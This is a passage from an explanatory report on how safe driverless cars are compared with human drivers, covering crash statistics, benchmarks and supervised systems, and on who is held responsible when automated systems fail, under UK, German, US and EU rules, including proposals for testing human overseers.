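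| Data up to | Million miles | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The true reduction is therefore very likely large, but 85% is as plausible as 98%. The rise from 92% to 95% is not evidence that the cars got safer.

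Waymo's count of serious crashes stayed at three over the last 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, the chance of no new serious crash over that distance was about 17%, so the result may be luck. Late police reports could also have kept the count down, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and marks the case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

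The injury and airbag figures are much firmer. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with a benchmark estimate of about 1,024 for human drivers, so its advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high.

### Why deaths take longer to compare

If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is exp(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *m* miles without a death, its rate is below 3/*m* with 95% confidence.

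In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was lower, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To estimate its rate to within 20%, it would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the national rate. Waymo would need 42 years to drive that far at its present four million miles a week.

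Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody would blame the robotaxi, but a comparison that ignores fault for human drivers has to ignore it for robotaxis too. A fleet with one death on its record needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim as a fleet with 275 million miles and no deaths.

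The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the same study. Waymo's cars had none, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

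To show a rate below 2.2, a fleet needs 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one or 286 million with two, so a single crash can decide whether the claim holds. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths, which seems right.

### Who checks the figures

Critics want more independent evaluations, Quartz reports, because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) presents the IIHS study as independent. The institute chose its own method and benchmark, but it used Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The study is also a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

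A company would find it hard to hide an injury crash, since the other people involved can go to the police, a lawyer or a newspaper. Waymo also publishes the reference number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can look for missing ones, though mileage is harder for them to check.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The injury figure is based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A claim usually requires someone to allege fault, so claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do.

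In the same study, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This helps to answer CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, which suggests that the results might look less impressive beside new cars with driver assistance. Cars have improved since 2021, but probably not enough to close that gap.

### How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

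The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because those people are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver needs a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. As a rough correction, if impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of the 58 expected serious crashes, the other 29 would still be nearly ten times Waymo's three.

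Geography makes more difference. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo's is higher partly because it allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, whereas the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, and the IIHS rates imply 76% fewer. For reportable crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The San Francisco figure may be too low because their benchmark includes easier suburban driving, but there are still large differences between cities that the national figure does not show.

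Driverless cars also often travel empty, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that 66% of the more severe crashes injured someone when a human was driving, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for those carrying passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is a good reply, but the injury figure still overstates how much safer a passenger would be.

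All of these results apply to mapped cities with almost no snow. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents that led California to ban the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

They also apply only to Waymo, which filed 455 of the 456 crash reports in 2021–24 that gave the driver as "none". Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so selecting only reports marked "none" would leave them out. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies in San Francisco, over about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise.

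### What crash counts leave out

These figures don't include cases where a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses in the autumn of 2025. Human drivers who do this also go uncounted unless someone notices, so the crash comparison remains fair, but it doesn't reveal a fault that could kill a child.

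Stalled cars cause a similar problem. Waymo points out that its figures include collisions in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, but they can't include a crash between two other cars swerving around it, or harm to a patient whose ambulance it delayed. A crash count would include almost none of the disruption that Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco power cut. These harms are probably much smaller than the hundreds of injury crashes avoided, but nobody has measured them.

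The accident record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Since it won't disclose how often its cars receive help, outsiders can't tell how many of the avoided crashes the cars would have avoided alone. A competitor that copied the software but employed fewer or less skilled remote staff might have a worse record.

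### Cars with a supervising driver

Driver-assistance systems that people can buy pair a person with a machine, but the evidence that this makes driving safer is disappointing. In 2024 IIHS and an affiliated institute used police reports and insurance claims to study Nissan and BMW cars with systems that steer and control speed, and found no convincing evidence that this automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have, does roughly halve the rate at which cars run into the one in front.

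IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions the risks of inattention and complacency. In 2024, the institute rated how well 14 systems that need a supervising driver kept that driver attentive, and it judged 11 of them poor. But researchers using insurance data often can't tell whether a system was switched on when the car crashed, so they could miss a small benefit or a small harm.

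Professional test drivers seem to do better. In the 2024 San Francisco comparison, test cars with a trained supervisor crashed about as often as human drivers did, even though the software was still under development. Teoh and colleagues list 25 reportable crashes of supervised Waymo cars alongside the 64 driverless ones. They could not calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars because Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless trips.

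Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it, and some cars later ran without one. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, more than four times the human rate of police-reported crashes in the IIHS study. But if only 22% of the 14 would have been reported to the police, as in the industry's earlier reports, the rate would be about four per million, the same as for human drivers. The share is probably higher, because the reporting threshold rose just before the service started.

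Tesla doesn't publish separate mileage for cars with and without a monitor, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether removing the monitor changed the crash rate. It also blacks out the crash descriptions that would settle the question.

### Driverless metros and mine trucks

Driverless metros have carried passengers for over 40 years with very few serious accidents, one of them the Yokohama crash. Metros with drivers are also very safe, so a difference between the two would take a long time to show. Trains with and without drivers shared a stretch of track in Nuremberg, Germany, from 2008 until about the start of 2010. This was the best opportunity to compare them, but it was far too short to reveal a difference in accidents this rare.

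Most comparisons between metro lines also fail to separate the effect of removing the driver from the effect of platform doors, which many driverless lines have. In Hong Kong, where the trains had drivers, installing platform doors cut railway suicides by about 60%. A city that installed doors and removed its drivers in the same year might credit automation with lives that the doors had saved.

Mining companies make stronger claims. Rio Tinto, which began using driverless haul trucks in Western Australia in 2008, says that nobody has been injured because of them. This is plausible because the mine controls who may enter the haul roads, and every other vehicle there transmits its position to the trucks. But the claim doesn't show how often the trucks collide, since a truck without a driver can hit a rock wall and hurt nobody. In 2014, at another company's mine in the same region, a driverless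 truck turned into the path of a water truck and slightly injured its driver. Mines would have to publish collisions per hour of operation for trucks with and without drivers to show whether driverless trucks collide less often or whether fewer people are there to be hurt.

### Removing only the driver

None of these records isolates the effect of removing the person. A Waymo differs from an ordinary car in its sensors, software, speed and remote staff, as well as its empty driver's seat. To measure that effect alone, a company would have to run the same cars with the same software on the same streets and randomly assign supervising drivers to some of them.

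*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) estimates how many contacts with other road users or objects trained operators prevented while on board for 6.1 million miles. Whenever an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done if left alone. They counted 18 real contacts, most of them minor, and 29 simulated ones that the operators had apparently prevented. By this estimate, the operators prevented 62% of the 47 contacts.

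The supervising drivers were clearly useful at that stage, but the figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about how other road users would react, and it describes software from 2019 or earlier. As the software improves, supervisors may eventually stop helping, just as a reviewer can make a very accurate machine's results worse.

A randomised trial would find that point, but at Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would need about 530 million miles in each group to detect a 20% difference between cars with and without a supervisor. At 15 miles an hour, the supervised group would need about 35 million hours of supervision. Detecting a halving of the rate would take about 73 million miles in each group.

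A cheaper approach would use the miles that companies already drive. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make companies report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Researchers could then compare crash rates in a city just before and just after a company removed its supervising drivers. The comparison would still favour driverless operation somewhat, because companies remove supervising drivers where they expect the cars to do well. But it would come much closer to measuring the effect of removing them than any comparison with ordinary drivers can.

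## Who is responsible when nobody operates the machine

Even if cars turn out to be safer without a supervising driver, someone has to be held responsible for the crashes that still happen. Courts and insurers usually start with the driver. Without one, responsibility could lie with the software company, the firm that runs the fleet, a remote assistant who gave bad advice, or the regulator that allowed the car on the road.

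### Refusing, explaining and answering

One argument for keeping a person in the loop, regardless of accident rates, is that an action with serious consequences needs somebody who can refuse to carry it out, explain it afterwards and answer for it, for example by paying compensation or losing a job. A machine can stop itself and keep a log, but punishing it achieves nothing.

The best-known refusal was in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A refusal like his requires time to think and the freedom to disagree. Explaining an action requires knowing how the machine reached its result, and it is fair to hold people accountable for an action only if they could have changed it.

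Suppose a program makes 300 loan decisions a day and a bank clerk signs them. The clerk has about a minute and a half for each, can't see why the program turned an applicant down, and has a manager who expects 300 signatures. In practice the clerk can't refuse to sign a decision or explain it, but the letter to the applicant still has the clerk's name on it.

A company could divide responsibility for an automated machine among different people. A supervisor with enough time could have the power to refuse, engineers could explain the program, and the company could pay for its mistakes. The accountability argument therefore supports making people responsible for a machine, but they don't all have to be in its operating loop.

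### The moral crumple zone

The clerk is in a moral crumple zone, a term from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in this position takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

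Elish finds a similar problem in aviation. American rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and autopilot work together. If the handover causes an accident, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has officially worked, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

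Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could detect the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault.

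Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so her paper can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives her some support. Participants read about crashes in cars that a driver and a machine controlled together, and they blamed the driver more than the machine when both had made a mistake.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

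Soon after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The county where the crash happened had once run a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019 Yavapai's chief prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Fortune (2019) reported that she gave no reasons and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

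Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

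The accident investigation supports both sides, since the NTSB faulted both Uber and Vasquez. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked up and it was reasonable to hold her responsible for not doing so. But she had no say over the software, the delayed braking or the decision to have one operator in each car, and nobody who made those decisions faced a criminal charge. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and close its Arizona test programme.

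One person's lapse is also easier to prove than a company's. A camera had filmed Vasquez looking down, whereas dozens of engineers and managers had each contributed a little to the car's design. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. The Yavapai prosecutor didn't explain her decision, so it is impossible to know whether the difference in difficulty of proof influenced her.

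The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had no operator to prosecute. Prosecutors pursued the company, but for hiding what had happened, not for the crash itself. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Britain's answer

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for driving from the person in the seat to companies. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring the car keeps driving safely and legally. If nobody in the car is in charge, an organisation licensed as an operator must oversee the journey and take responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

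Someone who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the UK Act protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives. The protection ends if the car demands that the user take over and the time allowed runs out. But the car must still deal safely with a user who does not respond. For example, if a user sleeps through the demand and the car stops in the fast lane of a motorway when it should have stopped somewhere safer, the user keeps the protection.

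The user also has some protection after taking over. If the car has already created a danger, the user is not guilty of a resulting driving offence unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This rule fits the evidence on slow takeovers far better than one that makes the driver responsible as soon as an alarm sounds.

The Act also lets the government seek an explanation by requiring a company to hand over information and send staff to answer questions. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information carries up to five years in prison. A more serious offence applies if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

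These offences punish concealment. If a company discloses everything and its car still makes a fatal mistake, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the Act does not create a company offence equivalent to dangerous driving. Prosecutors would have to use general offences such as corporate manslaughter, which are hard to apply when many people contributed to a decision.

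Most of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that the rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but much of the rest still needs detailed regulations. The government intends to complete the system in the second half of 2027. From January 2027, companies may market a car as "self-driving" only if the government has approved it as self-driving, so fewer drivers should misunderstand their responsibilities.

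London's first robotaxis, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September 2026, do not use the new permits. According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), they have private hire licences, so the law requires a human. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Transport for London granted the licences in August.

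The new Act would not protect these safety drivers even if all of it were in force. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", which is what a safety driver does. The law would therefore still treat the people most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone as ordinary drivers. Vasquez would have been in the same position.

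### Germany and the American drone rule

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021, provided that a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a person with technical qualifications set by regulation, but does not need to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can't resolve a situation, it proposes a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a safe state. The vehicle must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

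The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage even if nobody was at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. Supervisors are responsible only for their own duties, such as properly assessing a proposed manoeuvre. This gives them more real power than the bank clerk has. But a supervisor with a backlog like the one in San Francisco could still be blamed for a slow answer when the employer had put too few people on duty.

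The pilot of a small commercial drone in the United States is currently directly responsible for its flight. The proposed Part 108 rules would shift most of that responsibility to the operating organisation. This is reasonable when the flight coordinator cannot steer the drone, although the organisation could still discipline a coordinator for not stopping it in time.

| Rule | Who answers for the driving or flying | What the remaining person must do | Status in late 2026 |
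|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act, user-in-charge | Authorised self-driving entity | Take over when the car demands it | Not in force |
| UK Act, nobody in charge | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator for problems on the journey | Whatever the operator's licence requires | Passenger permits available; licensing not in force |
| German law | Vehicle's keeper, for damage | Assess manoeuvres, switch off the system, contact passengers | In force |
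| US small drones | Pilot | Fly or supervise the drone | In force |
| US Part 108 | Operating organisation | Monitor and give simple commands | Proposed |

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act deals more with what the overseer can do before an accident than with who pays afterward. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include programs that rank job applicants or assess people for credit.

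An employer that uses a program to rank job applicants must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The maker must enable that person to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to notice when it is behaving oddly, for example by rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment. The overseer must also be able to interpret its scores correctly, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the program safely.

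The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

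### Green's objection and the reply

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most people cannot do what such policies expect of them. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules can do harm. An agency can buy a flawed program it would otherwise struggle to defend, and make it seem acceptable by promising that an official will check every decision. When the program harms someone, the agency can blame the official. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it.

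A nominal reviewer can also weaken the rights of the person affected. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to have a human sign off. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

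Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires effective oversight, so a clerk who signs 300 decisions a day would not satisfy it. It also warns of automation bias and places duties on the maker as well as the overseer. This is a good answer to the claim that the law only requires somebody to be present, but a weaker one to Green's first objection, because Article 14 requires makers to enable people to oversee a system without setting a standard for how well those people must do it. The experiments on reviewers also found that making overseers aware of automation bias doesn't remove it. Wilson and colleagues think the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear.

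### How to test an overseer

Regulators could define "effective" more precisely by requiring tests. The easiest test uses existing records. Suppose a program that decides benefit claims is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer overturns three of its 5,000 decisions. The program made about 100 mistakes, so the reviewer caught at most three of them. A larger number of reversals would not prove that the review works, because some could be wrong, so the agency would also need to add cases with known errors.

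Surprise drills, held on ordinary shifts with the usual workload, are needed to test whether an overseer can stop a system. The tester introduces a harmless fault and measures how long the overseer takes to bring the system to a safe state. Even if the overseer does so in time in each of 50 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, which may be acceptable for a program that ranks job applicants but not for one that controls a chemical plant.

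A regulator should also use interviews and pay records to find out what happens to people who intervene, because testing the stop button won't show whether they are penalized for pressing it. An overseer who loses a bonus each time has little real authority to stop the machine.

Test results would also make it easier to assign responsibility fairly. If an owner learns that its reviewers catch only a tenth of serious errors and keeps using the system unchanged, it cannot reasonably blame a reviewer for missing the next one. Uber, for example, could have regularly checked its in-car recordings to learn whether its operators were watching the road.
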